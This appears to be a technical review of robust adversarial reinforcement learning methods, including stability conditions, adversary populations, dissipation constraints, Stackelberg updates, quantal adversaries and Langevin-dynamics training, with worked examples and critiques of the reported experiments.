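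### Two ways to lose control

The main example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Rᵤ = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

The first failure starts from K = −4.6 and L = 0. The gain there is 1.33, which violates the condition, even though the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step when there is no disturbance. When the adversary trains with K fixed, L rises until the factor 0.63 + 0.15L reaches 1, at L ≈ 2.47, and the system becomes unstable. A smaller step size does not help, because the updates correctly increase the adversary's payoff, which has no maximum. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and the updates still left the stable region.

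The other failure starts from K = −6.6, where the gain is 0.95 and the condition holds. The adversary trains to its best reply, L = −2.56, without trouble. Training then holds L fixed and improves K, and this time the protagonist destabilises the system. The fixed adversary applies w = 2.56x however large x becomes, and so incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step. This penalty lowers the protagonist's cost by the same amount, while the state itself adds only x², so the protagonist can benefit from large states. As K rises towards −2.92, the system approaches instability and the protagonist's total cost falls without limit.

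Each player in this second case did exactly what alternating training requires. But a full best reply to a frozen opponent can be disastrous, and more thorough training in each phase makes this more likely.

### Retraining the adversary after every step

The remedy is to let only one player optimise fully. Zhang and colleagues proposed a double loop:

1. Start from a K that meets the robust stability condition.
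2. Hold K fixed, reset L to 0 and train the adversary until it reaches its best reply L(K).
3. Take one small step in K down the cost gradient, then return to step 2.

Both loops use the natural gradient, which here means the ordinary gradient corrected for how far the system strays in each direction. If the steps in K are small enough, every new K also meets the condition, so the next inner problem has a stable solution. K converges to its equilibrium value at a rate of order 1/N after N outer steps. The inner loop is faster because each step cuts the remaining error by at least a constant factor, but it has to converge for every step of the protagonist.

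In simulations, schemes that needed less computation often also worked. Both simultaneous GDA and one update per player in each round usually reached the equilibrium from a start that met the condition. But with several adversary updates per round, some of these starts still led to failure. Zhang and colleagues have no theory that distinguishes the schemes that work from those that don't.

They also suggest finding a suitable start by taking any K that stabilises the undisturbed system, measuring the worst-case gain at slightly different values of K, and moving K in the direction that lowers the gain until it falls below 1. From K = −4.6, this led to a start from which even single alternating updates converged. The procedure requires a way to measure the gain and is not guaranteed to bring it below 1.

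### The dispute over the condition

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer complained that the condition mainly serves to make an awkward term in the proofs manageable. The reviewer wanted assumptions about A, B and C instead, and noted that the paper does not rigorously prove the condition necessary. Zhang and colleagues answer in the paper that the condition is almost necessary for the inner problem to have a finite value, that it is standard in robust control, and that a routine computation can check it. After their reply, the reviewer found the experiments more convincing but the explanation of the condition still unsatisfactory.

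The example supports Zhang and colleagues on this point. A, B and C are the same for K = −4.6 and K = −6.6, so no assumption about the system alone could determine which K gives the adversary a finite problem.

A better objection is that a K that meets the condition is already a robust controller, since it limits the effect of every possible disturbance to the level that R_w prescribes. The double loop keeps such a controller safe while improving it, but someone has to supply the initial one. Another reviewer pointed out that the guaranteed rate is slow and that the faster version of the algorithm requires a model of the system.

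The example also differs from the usual form of RARL, which limits the adversary's force but does not penalize its use. Returns in RARL therefore stay finite, and the protagonist cannot gain from penalties on the adversary. The first failure can still occur when the adversary is too strong for an unprepared protagonist. In a simulator, the robot then falls over in every episode and learns nothing.

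### Wind from the north or the south

Vinitsky and colleagues studied a failure that can occur even when training runs smoothly. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on one direction, the robot learns to lean into that wind. It then leans even when there is no wind, and may fall.

Suppose the wind exerts a force w, which is 1 from the north or −1 from the south, and the robot applies a sideways force a, so the remaining force is w + a. Against a steady north wind, the robot learns a = −1, which cancels the wind. If the wind then turns, the remaining force is −2, twice as strong as the force on a robot that ignored the wind. If each wind is equally likely to blow for a whole episode, the average squared force is a² + 1, which is smallest at a = 0, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully instead.

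A typical single neural adversary cannot teach this, because it draws its push at each step from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. The robot can cancel the mean if the distribution is narrow, and the pushes cancel each other over time if it is wide. Producing a strong wind that keeps blowing from a direction the robot cannot predict requires a random choice between whole policies, made once per episode, as in a mixed equilibrium.

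Their method, robustness via adversary populations (RAP), makes this choice from a small set. Training starts with n adversary networks with different random weights and repeats these steps:

1. For each episode, pick one of the n adversaries at random, each with probability 1/n, and run it against the protagonist.
2. Update the protagonist with PPO on all the episodes.
3. Update each adversary with PPO on only the episodes it played.

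Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and gradient noise to make the adversaries differ, and on the fact that when a protagonist overfits to one adversary, another can exploit it. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different.

The adversaries' actions are added to the protagonist's, much as in an NR-MDP. The protagonist's commands range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. These limits apply separately, so the protagonist cannot cancel the adversary's push by staying at the edge of its own range. Every method was trained for 700 iterations of 100,000 steps, regardless of population size. Evaluating several small networks together added no running time, but memory ran out with more than eleven adversaries.

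### Swapping adversaries between runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by running each policy against adversaries from other training runs that differed only in the random seed. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three remained robust to adversaries from every run. The return at the end of ordinary adversarial training is therefore a poor measure of robustness, because it reflects performance only against the adversary used in training.

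The swap alone cannot rule out that the adversaries in a population were weaker. Tests with changed physics help because they involve no adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues ran such tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with ten seeds per method. They chose the training settings on a validation set that varied the torso's mass and the overall friction. On Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal. On the other two robots, the mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and the friction from 0.1 to 0.9. Eight held-out tests then gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and others the lowest. The table shows average returns.

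| Task and test | PPO | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

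A single adversary made almost no difference on the validation sets, though it nearly doubled the held-out return on Hopper. This is a much weaker result than Pinto and colleagues reported. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earlier work benefited from applying forces to carefully chosen parts of the legs.

The evidence for adversary populations comes mainly from Hopper, where they helped in five of the eight held-out tests. In those five, training against three adversaries gave returns of about 2,100 to 2,200, compared with about 1,200 for one. In the other three, both methods scored 500 to 600, while domain randomisation reached about 1,700. On HalfCheetah, five adversaries improved on one by 13 per cent in both sets of tests, but the spread across runs was about as large as the gain. On Ant, using a population changed the results by 2 per cent or less.

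On Hopper, the held-out return rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then tended to fall. One possible cause is that the adversaries share a fixed amount of simulation, so with ten of them, each gets about 10,000 steps per iteration and the protagonist spends part of its time against poorly trained opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

### An unexpected failure of domain randomisation

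Domain randomisation was meant to be a strong baseline in these tests because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction as the validation set. It did best on Hopper and Ant, but on HalfCheetah it did far worse than plain PPO, which was trained without any variation.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that the policy trained with domain randomisation did very well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. They attribute this partly to its objective, which maximises average performance. But the policy averaged 3864 over its own training range, compared with 5659 for PPO. The objective cannot by itself explain a low average, so the training must have failed to find a good policy, as they partly acknowledge. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The adversarial methods did not depend on the range in this way, which is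 an advantage when the suitable range is unknown.

Vinitsky and colleagues say they don't know why populations of adversaries help. A population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or training several adversaries may make it more likely that one is strong. They propose giving a single adversary a random input, which would let it behave like several. If this worked as well as a population, the first explanation would be more plausible.

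Tests against unfamiliar adversaries have since spread to other fields. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tests each protagonist against each adversary, with five standard wind episodes per pair. One protagonist excelled when its sensors were accurate, but against four of the adversaries the farm produced hardly more power than it would have without steering the turbines. In self-play training, the adversary came to dominate the protagonist, so the older problem of balancing the two remained.

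### Limiting what a disturbance can do

It is easier to knock a pendulum over than to balance it, so an adversary often learns faster than its opponent. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, dealt with this by constraining both players during training. Their method, DICARL, borrows the idea of dissipation from control theory. A function F(s) plays the part of stored energy, and a constraint limits how much a disturbance w can add to it in one step:

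E( F(s′) ) − F(s) ≤ ½ ( κ²|w| − |r| ).

Here r is the signal that disturbances should not affect much, and κ² is the permitted ratio between its total size and the total size of the disturbances. Summing the inequality over a whole episode cancels all but the first and last values of F. If F is never negative, the total of |r| is therefore at most κ² times the total of |w|, plus twice the initial value of F.

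DICARL trains a network to represent F and subtracts any violation of the inequality, multiplied by a weight, from both players' objectives. This gives the protagonist an extra incentive to stabilise the system and reduces the adversary's incentive to destabilise it.

The guarantee does not really cover the algorithm. Zhai and colleagues use the reward as r, but a walking robot earns its reward for speed, so a bound that keeps this reward small is undesirable. They also train F to match the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. The advantage is often negative, but the proof requires F to be nonnegative. The constraint is better seen as a regulariser inspired by the theory.

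Zhai and colleagues multiplied the masses of two body parts by ten factors each, from 0.1 to 1.9, and counted how many of the 100 combinations left a policy failing in less than 2 per cent of episodes. Each method used PPO, seven seeds and the same amount of simulation.

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
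| NR-MDP | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomisation | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| DICARL | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

DICARL's gain on Hopper is large, and its results on the other tasks are the best or close to it. In a second experiment, which tested stability more directly, Zhai and colleagues raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8, retraining at each level. On both pendulums, RARL's results dropped rapidly once the limit passed a certain point, while DICARL could use a stronger adversary. On HalfCheetah, which is hard to knock over, the limit made little difference to either method.

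A policy trained by DICARL also controlled a real quadcopter, without further training, as it carried up to 98.7 grams through racing gates. Its average error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32) but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). The flights did not include a policy trained by plain PPO, so they show that the method transfers to hardware but not how much the constraint contributed.

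### Anticipating the adversary's reply

In ordinary GDA, the protagonist treats the adversary as fixed, although the adversary will respond to whatever the protagonist does next. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build this response into the update. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it. This matches how people use robust policies, since they train the policy first and the world tests it afterwards. If the adversary's reply is ω(θ), the protagonist should follow the total gradient

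dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dω/dθ) · ∂J/∂ω.

The first term is the one GDA uses. In the second, dω/dθ predicts how the adversary will change as θ moves. The adversary's gradient is zero at its best reply and has to stay zero as θ moves, which determines dω/dθ. When θ and ω are single parameters, dω/dθ equals minus the mixed second derivative of the adversary's objective divided by its second derivative in ω. The algorithm adds a constant λ to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

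The function θω from matching pennies shows what the extra term does. With λ = 1 it equals −θ, so at step size 0.1 the first update from (1, 1) is

θ = 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 1,  ω = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

The squared distance from the solution falls from 2 to 1.81, whereas plain GDA raised it to 2.02. Later updates spiral inwards, each shrinking the squared distance by about 9 per cent on average. The protagonist accepts a smaller immediate gain because the adversary would exploit a larger one.

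In a zero-sum game, the extra term disappears once the adversary has reached its best reply, because ∂J/∂ω is then zero. It therefore matters only while the adversary is still learning, or when the adversary's objective is not the exact opposite of the protagonist's. Huang and colleagues also change that objective. Their adversary maximises

q × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − q) × (best possible return),

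where the best possible return is what an expert could achieve under the same disturbance. A third policy, trained alongside the other two, estimates it. Suppose one disturbance makes a task impossible, so that everyone scores 0, and another allows a score of 100 but holds the protagonist to 20. An ordinary adversary, with q = 1, prefers the first. At q = 0.5 the first is worth 0 and the second 40, so the adversary chooses a problem that the protagonist can learn to solve.

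This made a great difference in a simulated motorway task, where the protagonist had to merge from a ramp and the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations, the ordinary adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist arrived. The protagonist could then only drive into the end of the ramp, and its return stayed at the minimum. With the new objective at q = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and move straight across to the far lane. It also coped much better when Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10.

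In the second test, a lunar lander's commands took effect late, and the adversary chose the delay, up to ten steps. The new method did best at fixed delays of 0 to 3 steps, and no method did well beyond 4. Setting q to 0.4 or 0.5 worked, but 0.6 already made the protagonist too cautious. An automatic rule for adjusting q did about as well as the best fixed values.

To separate the two ideas, Huang and colleagues kept the new objective and replaced only the update rule. Both GDA and a scheme with three adversary updates per protagonist update were less stable and varied more between runs. So anticipation helps beyond what the objective provides, at least on small problems with five seeds. But it requires second derivatives, which form a table of n² numbers for a network with n parameters, so even 10,000 parameters need 100 million entries. Approximations exist, but Huang and colleagues left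 them for later work. The expert policy also needs its own simulation.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a Stackelberg formulation for a similar reason, to train several cooperating agents. It penalises each policy for changing its output when an adversary slightly perturbs its input. When the policy and the adversary are equal players, a small change in the perturbation can cause a large change in the policy. Making the policy the leader smooths the policy's optimisation problem and makes training more stable.

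### Starting with a clumsy adversary

Reddi and colleagues let the adversary begin by acting at random and become more purposeful as the protagonist improves. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), adds a bonus for randomness to the adversary's objective, with a weight T called the temperature. At the solution, the adversary chooses a push b in state s with probability proportional to

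exp( −Q(s, b)/T ),

where Q is the protagonist's expected return after that push. Take three pushes that leave the protagonist with returns of 10, 8 and 4. At T = 10 the adversary picks them with probabilities of about 25, 30 and 45 per cent. At T = 1 it picks the last one 98 per cent of the time. Game theorists call the result a quantal response equilibrium, and it approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero. At very high temperatures, the adversary is mere noise, and the protagonist faces an ordinary maximisation problem.

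QARL lowers the temperature T only as fast as the protagonist's performance allows. It draws T from a probability distribution and, after each iteration, moves this distribution towards a target concentrated near zero. The new distribution must stay close to the old one, and the protagonist's estimated return must stay above a threshold. If the return drops too low, the temperature stops falling or rises again. The designer must still tune this threshold for each task. On a hopping task it was 5, a return below which the policy was useless.

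Reddi and colleagues retested RARL on 15 MuJoCo problems, and QARL did best in the comparison. They trained a new adversary against each frozen protagonist, which is a harder test than swapping adversaries between runs. In this test, QARL's return was 4.2 per cent higher than that of SAC trained alone, while RARL's was lower than SAC's. Under changed conditions with no adversary, QARL did 48.7 per cent better than SAC, nearly five times RARL's improvement.

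Starting with an easy adversary does not by itself explain QARL's advantage. Reddi and colleagues also applied the same automatic schedule to the adversary's force limit, so that the adversary started out purposeful but weak. That version did 14.7 per cent worse than SAC against a new adversary and 3.3 per cent worse under changed conditions. An older method that raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule did 18.0 per cent worse than SAC on the first test and 11.7 per cent better on the second. A possible reason for QARL's advantage is that a random adversary pushes at full strength in many directions, so the protagonist never learns to compensate for a push from only one direction.

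In a maze where an adversary blew wind at a four-legged robot, RARL's policy failed to reach the goal. QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg and move with the other three, and could still reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training.

### Easing off before a fall

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the learned adversary and try to make its attacks more useful or the value estimates less erratic. In UACER, Wu and colleagues gave both of QARL's players a set of critics instead of the usual two, because an error in a single critic can mislead the policy while the opponent keeps changing. UACER combines the critics' average with a term for how much they disagree. Early in training, this term favours actions whose value is uncertain, which encourages exploration. Later, the estimates become more conservative. They report better performance and stability than QARL on several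 MuJoCo tasks, though UACER requires training more networks.

CoDRA, Lee and Lee's method for restraining the adversary's force, greatly reduced falls on the double pendulum. Under a constant test force of 4, its policy fell in 8 per cent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 per cent for the other methods tested at that force. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit, it fell in 78 per cent and the others in 87 to 100 per cent. CoDRA had no such lead on the single pendulum, which recovers more easily and whose episodes do not end with a fall. This pattern would be expected if restraint matters most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage. The method has no formal stability guarantee, although its objective resembles the gain in H-infinity control.

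Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, make the restraint on the adversary depend on the state. They observed that a walking robot trained against an ordinary adversary spends much of its time nearly on the ground and barely moving, where it learns little. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing, for example by growing as the torso drops below a set height. The adversary loses reward for keeping the robot on the ground, which gives it an incentive to weaken its attacks when the robot is already close to failing.

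On a two-legged running task with five seeds, this gave higher returns and less variation than an adversary that ignored risk, while an adversary that attacked harder in risky states badly disrupted training. But a designer must again define failure in advance by choosing the quantities and thresholds in R(s), which learned adversaries were meant to make unnecessary.

RACER also penalises disagreement between a player's two critics. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates, so when adversarial pushes make the critics disagree more, the values become too low. The penalty is the squared difference between the estimates divided by the typical size of the values, which Wu and colleagues intend as a correction for the scale of the rewards. The correction is only partial, because doubling every value quadruples the critics' main squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the penalty has less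 influence on tasks with large rewards.

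## Langevin sampling of protagonists and adversaries, from 2020

A population of three or five adversaries roughly approximates a mixed strategy, in which a player draws a whole network at random from a probability distribution. Langevin sampling aims to sample from the full distribution by adding noise to the gradient steps, so that the weights keep moving and visit good settings more often than bad ones. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, trained both protagonist and adversary this way and reported more robust policies than with GDA or extragradient. But the version they prefer in practice has no adversary, which makes it doubtful that the gains come from solving the game.

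### Gradient steps with noise

To minimise a function g(z), stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) repeats the update

z ← z − η∇g(z) + √(2η) · τ · ξ,

where η is the step size, τ is the noise scale and ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. At τ = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent. With noise, z never settles. If the steps are small and there are enough of them, z visits each region with a probability density proportional to

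exp(−g(z)/τ²).

If g is lower by 1 at one point than at another, the lower point is 2.7 times as likely at τ = 1, 55 times as likely at τ = 0.5, and more than 10⁴³ times as likely at τ = 0.1, so in effect only the minimum is then sampled. The word "stochastic" in the name refers to separate randomness in the gradient, which may be estimated from a batch of data.

Noise can carry z out of a shallow dip where plain gradient descent would get stuck. The time this takes grows roughly exponentially with the depth of the dip divided by τ², so a small τ gives a sample that is accurate in theory but takes very long to obtain.

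### A game over distributions

The return J(θ, ω) is not concave in the protagonist's weights θ or convex in the adversary's weights ω. But if the protagonist draws θ from a distribution p and the adversary draws ω from a distribution q, the expected return is linear in p for a fixed q, because doubling the probability of some θ doubles its contribution to the average. The game then has the same form as matching pennies, except that each player has infinitely many choices.

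Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this fact for a different game. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Their starting point is mirror descent, a classical method for games with finitely many choices, which they extended to continuous ones. In each round, the protagonist's version multiplies the probability of every θ by a factor that depends on how well it does against the current q:

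new p(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp( η · E_{ω∼q} J(θ, ω) ).

The adversary uses the same update, but with a minus sign in front of the return. Suppose the protagonist has three policies with equal probabilities and returns of 1, 0 and −1. After one round at η = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Hsieh and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the average of all the distributions so far has a value within order 1/√T of the equilibrium value. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A version with a look-ahead step, much like extragradient, improves the rate to 1/T, but only if the derivatives are exact rather than noisy estimates. These rates hold for any network architecture as long as the payoffs are bounded, a far stronger guarantee than GDA has. But the method can't be run exactly, because no computer can store a probability for every possible setting of a network's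 weights.

### Drawing samples from the next round

Starting from a uniform distribution and applying the update repeatedly gives a formula for any later round:

p_T(θ) ∝ exp( η · Σ_{s<T} E_{ω∼q_s} J(θ, ω) ).

SGLD can sample from a distribution of this form because it requires only the gradient of the exponent. A trainer can estimate that gradient from adversaries drawn in earlier rounds, so each round's samples of the two players can be used to draw the next round's samples.

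The sum over s is the difficulty, because round T needs the samples from every earlier round and the total work grows with T². Over 1,000 rounds, the trainer would have to reuse old batches about half a million times. Hsieh and colleagues took two shortcuts. They summarised each distribution by its mean, estimated with a running average of the SGLD iterates, and they let each player respond only to the opponent's latest mean. Their convergence rates don't cover either shortcut. In their GAN experiments, the simplified algorithm fitted clusters of points more accurately than the standard optimiser Adam. Judging by eye, they found that it still produced reasonable images of bedrooms after 100,000 iterations, when Adam's output had degenerated into noise.

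### One vector in place of a distribution

The mean of an optimal mixed strategy can do as badly as the worst fixed action, because averaging removes the randomness. In the one-state NR-MDP where the reward is the square of the executed action, the best strategy is to toss a coin between the actions 1 and −1, whose mean is 0. If the protagonist plays 0, the adversary also plays 0 and the reward is 0, the lowest possible value.

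In matching pennies, replacing a player's sampled parameters with their mean does not change the average return, because the return is linear in each player's parameter. The return of a neural policy is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of a network that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right does not produce a network that chooses a side at random.

MixedNE-LD uses both shortcuts. It starts from random weights θ₁ and ω₁, and in round t it does the following:

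1. Make working copies of θₜ and ωₜ, and start a running average for each player at the same values.
2. Take Kₜ noisy gradient steps with the working copies. The protagonist's copy climbs J against the frozen ωₜ, and the adversary's copy descends J against the frozen θₜ. Each step adds noise of size √(2η)·τ.
3. After each of these steps, set each running average to (1 − β) times its old value plus β times the working copy.
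4. Set θₜ₊₁ to (1 − β)θₜ plus β times the protagonist's running average, and update ω in the same way.

The output is the last θ, a single weight vector, which with DDPG's deterministic networks gives a single deterministic policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues partly acknowledge this, as they present sampling as a more stable way to train and leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

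The robot experiments also used β = 0.9, which gives the latest step so much weight that the average can hardly summarise a distribution. With one inner step, the new θ is 19 per cent the old θ and 81 per cent the result of a noisy gradient step, so a round of MixedNE-LD is a round of GDA with noise and a slightly shorter step. With many inner steps, 81 per cent of the new θ still comes from the last inner step and 8 per cent from the one before.

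### A polynomial with a trap

The theoretical case for noise rests on small polynomials. In the main example, θ maximises and ω minimises

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω,

with both between −2 and 2. The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is (0, 0), where f = 0. The gradients are

∂f/∂θ = ω(2θω − 1),  ∂f/∂ω = θ(2θω − 1).

Both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 0.5. On that curve f, the protagonist's payoff, is at its lowest possible value, −0.25, which is the best the adversary can do. GDA can stop on the curve even though the protagonist would gain by moving in either direction.

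The reason is easiest to see with infinitely small steps, when GDA becomes a continuous motion in which θ changes at the rate ω(2θω − 1) and ω at the rate −θ(2θω − 1). The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ω², then changes at the rate

2θω(2θω − 1) − 2θω(2θω − 1) = 0.

The pair can only move along a circle around the origin. From (0.6, 1.2), where its squared distance from the origin is 1.8, it moves clockwise until it meets the curve at about (1.28, 0.39) and stops.

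Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that this happens from every start with θω above 0.5. They add that GDA and extragradient, which share the same continuous limit, converge to the equilibrium from other starts. That is wrong for the continuous motion, because the conservation law in their own proof implies that only a pair starting at (0, 0) ends there. Inside the circle of radius 1, θω never reaches 0.5, so the pair circles forever at its original distance. Outside that circle, the pair gets stuck even if θω starts low. From (1.5, 0), where θω is 0, it moves anticlockwise and gets stuck at about (1.46, 0.34).

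Their plots of runs that start near the equilibrium differ slightly from the continuous theory, which leaves out the finite steps that real algorithms take. Close to the equilibrium, θ²ω² is negligible and f is nearly −θω, which is matching pennies with the sign reversed. On that function, extragradient spirals inwards, while GDA with alternating turns circles the equilibrium. This fits their observation that extragradient tends to do better than GDA near the equilibrium, but the advantage comes from the finite step size.

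They also considered Newton's method, which divides each player's gradient by its second derivative. In its continuous form, the method keeps the product θω constant, so it cannot reach (0, 0) from any starting point where θω is nonzero. This is meant to answer the objection that practical optimisers adapt their step sizes, but those optimisers do not use exact second derivatives, so the result is weak evidence about how they behave.

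### What the noise does

For noisy steps, Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that two updates from any point on the curve lower the expected product:

E(θ₃ω₃) = 0.5 − 4η²( η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 14η² ).

At η = 0.1 and θ₁ = ω₁ = √0.5, the expected product falls from 0.5 to 0.4904. They describe this as a decrease in the distance to the equilibrium, but the product is not the distance, as the start at (1.5, 0) shows. The expected squared distance, calculated for the same two steps, rises from 1 to about 1.82. In each step, noise adds 0.2 to the expected square of each coordinate, and the gradient does not tend to bring the pair back. The noise therefore moves the pair off the curve, but on average it also moves the pair further from the equilibrium.

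The formula assumes a noise scale of 1, but the plotted runs used 0.01. At that scale, the calculated fall in the product over two steps is about 0.0000004, roughly 24,000 times less. Yet MixedNE-LD left the curve after a few iterations in those runs. The theorem does not apply to this result because it covers plain noisy GDA, without inner loops or averages.

A more likely explanation is the inner loop, which took 50 steps per round in these runs. At (1.28, 0.39), the protagonist is at the bottom of its valley, so with ω frozen, any small displacement of θ grows by 3 per cent per step, or more than fourfold in 50 steps. Ordinary GDA stays on the curve because the adversary corrects each displacement before it can grow. Noise supplies the first displacement here, but the many steps against a frozen adversary cause most of the movement away from the curve. The experiment did not include GDA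 with the same inner loop and no noise, which would have separated the two effects.

A more ambitious argument about large networks approximates J by a quadratic and treats each direction in weight space as a separate two-player problem. If each problem has a trap, training succeeds only if the starting point avoids all of them. With a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the trap in each of 100 directions, the overall chance is about 1 in 38,000. This calculation assumes that the directions are independent, but in a real network they interact, and nobody has shown that they contain traps of this kind.

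The last polynomial, f = θ²ω², has a line of equilibria at ω = 0. GDA stops at one of them, while MixedNE-LD keeps moving among them. All of these equilibria have the same value, so the movement gains the protagonist nothing in this game, although Kamalaruban and colleagues count it as an advantage.

### Eight simulated robots

The main experiments applied MixedNE-LD to action-robust DDPG in the NR-MDP form, where the environment executes a blend of the two players' actions. The adversary's share of the blend, α, was 0.1. The tasks were Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Swimmer, Reacher, Humanoid and InvertedPendulum. All methods used 500,000 environment steps, five seeds and networks of two 64-unit layers. The two baselines changed only the rule for updating the players. One used GDA, and the other used Extra-Adam, a form of extragradient with adaptive step sizes.

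Kamalaruban and colleagues trained agents with the standard mass and friction, then tested them at other values without an adversary. They report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines to changes in mass and to changes in friction. It also did well on InvertedPendulum, which they call a failure case for the earlier action-robust work, but that failure was in the PR-MDP version, so these runs do not repeat it exactly. Further tests combined changes in mass or friction with disturbed actions.

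They repeated the comparison with TD3 in place of DDPG, at α = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. This version also beat SAC, which had no robust training, on every task except Walker. In a smaller experiment, they used the basic policy gradient to train an agent that moves along a line with several peaks of reward. A random move replaced the agent's chosen one with some probability, which they set to 0.2 in training and varied from 0 to 0.4 in testing. The noisy updates again gave the more robust policies.

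The tuning favoured MixedNE-LD. Every method was tuned separately for each task over six levels of action noise, but MixedNE-LD was also tuned over four initial values of τ, which gave it 24 combinations to each baseline's six. If all settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 24 would beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. With five seeds per setting, chance differences can be large. The selected values of τ ranged from 0.01 on Walker and HalfCheetah to 0.00001 on Swimmer, so there was no single good value to use on a new task.

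### Noise first, inner steps later

The number of inner steps was not constant. It followed the schedule

Kₜ = min( 15, ⌊(1 + 10⁻⁵)ᵗ⌋ ),

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives one inner step until about update 69,000, then two, and reaches 15 at about update 271,000. If the algorithm makes one outer update per environment step, the 500,000 updates contain about 4.7 million inner steps, or 9.4 times as many as GDA makes from the same experience. With one update per ten environment steps, the schedule would never leave 1 and there would be no extra cost.

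Each inner step also trains the critic on a new batch and updates the slowly changing copies of the networks that supply its targets. Under the first assumption, MixedNE-LD's critic therefore gets 9.4 times as much training as the baselines' critics. The environment steps are equal, as intended, but the comparison mixes the effect of the noise with that of the extra critic training.

The noise scale at update t is its initial value times (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵)ᵗ, so it halves about every 14,000 updates. It has fallen to about 1/32 of its initial level by the time the schedule adds a second inner step, and to less than 1/700,000 by the time the schedule reaches 15 steps. The algorithm therefore runs as noisy GDA at first and as nearly noiseless GDA with long inner loops later. It never takes many inner steps with substantial noise, which sampling from a distribution would require.

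Even the largest initial noise, τ = 0.01, is small for the sampling formula, because it makes the exponent 10,000 times the return. A policy whose return is only 0.001 higher should then be about 22,000 times as likely, and returns in these tasks can reach the thousands. A sampler that reached this distribution would almost always draw the best policies, with little of the variety of a mixed strategy.

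### The version without an adversary

Kamalaruban and colleagues then removed the adversary by setting α = 0 and kept a single inner step. This reduces the algorithm to standard DDPG with noise in the policy's updates, and it requires the same amount of computation as DDPG. They found that it was still significantly more robust than the baselines, including those trained against an adversary. They prefer this simpler version in practice because the full algorithm is computationally demanding.

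This is the most informative result in the paper. This version has no opponent, so there is no game and a mixed equilibrium has no meaning. It also lacks the long inner loops and the additional critic training. If it does about as well as the full method, most of the gain probably comes from adding noise to the policy's weights, and the two-player argument about traps is not needed to explain that gain.

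Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest why noise alone might help. SGLD with one player samples from the distribution p that maximises

E_{θ∼p} J(θ) + λH(p),

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out p is, and λ = τ². The solution is proportional to exp(J(θ)/λ), and it can favour a wide region of good weights over a narrow peak. Take a peak with return 1 and a plateau ten times as wide with return 0.9. At λ = 0.1, the plateau gets 79 per cent of the probability. A policy on the plateau may well tolerate changes in the robot too, if a change in mass affects its behaviour much as a small change in its weights would.

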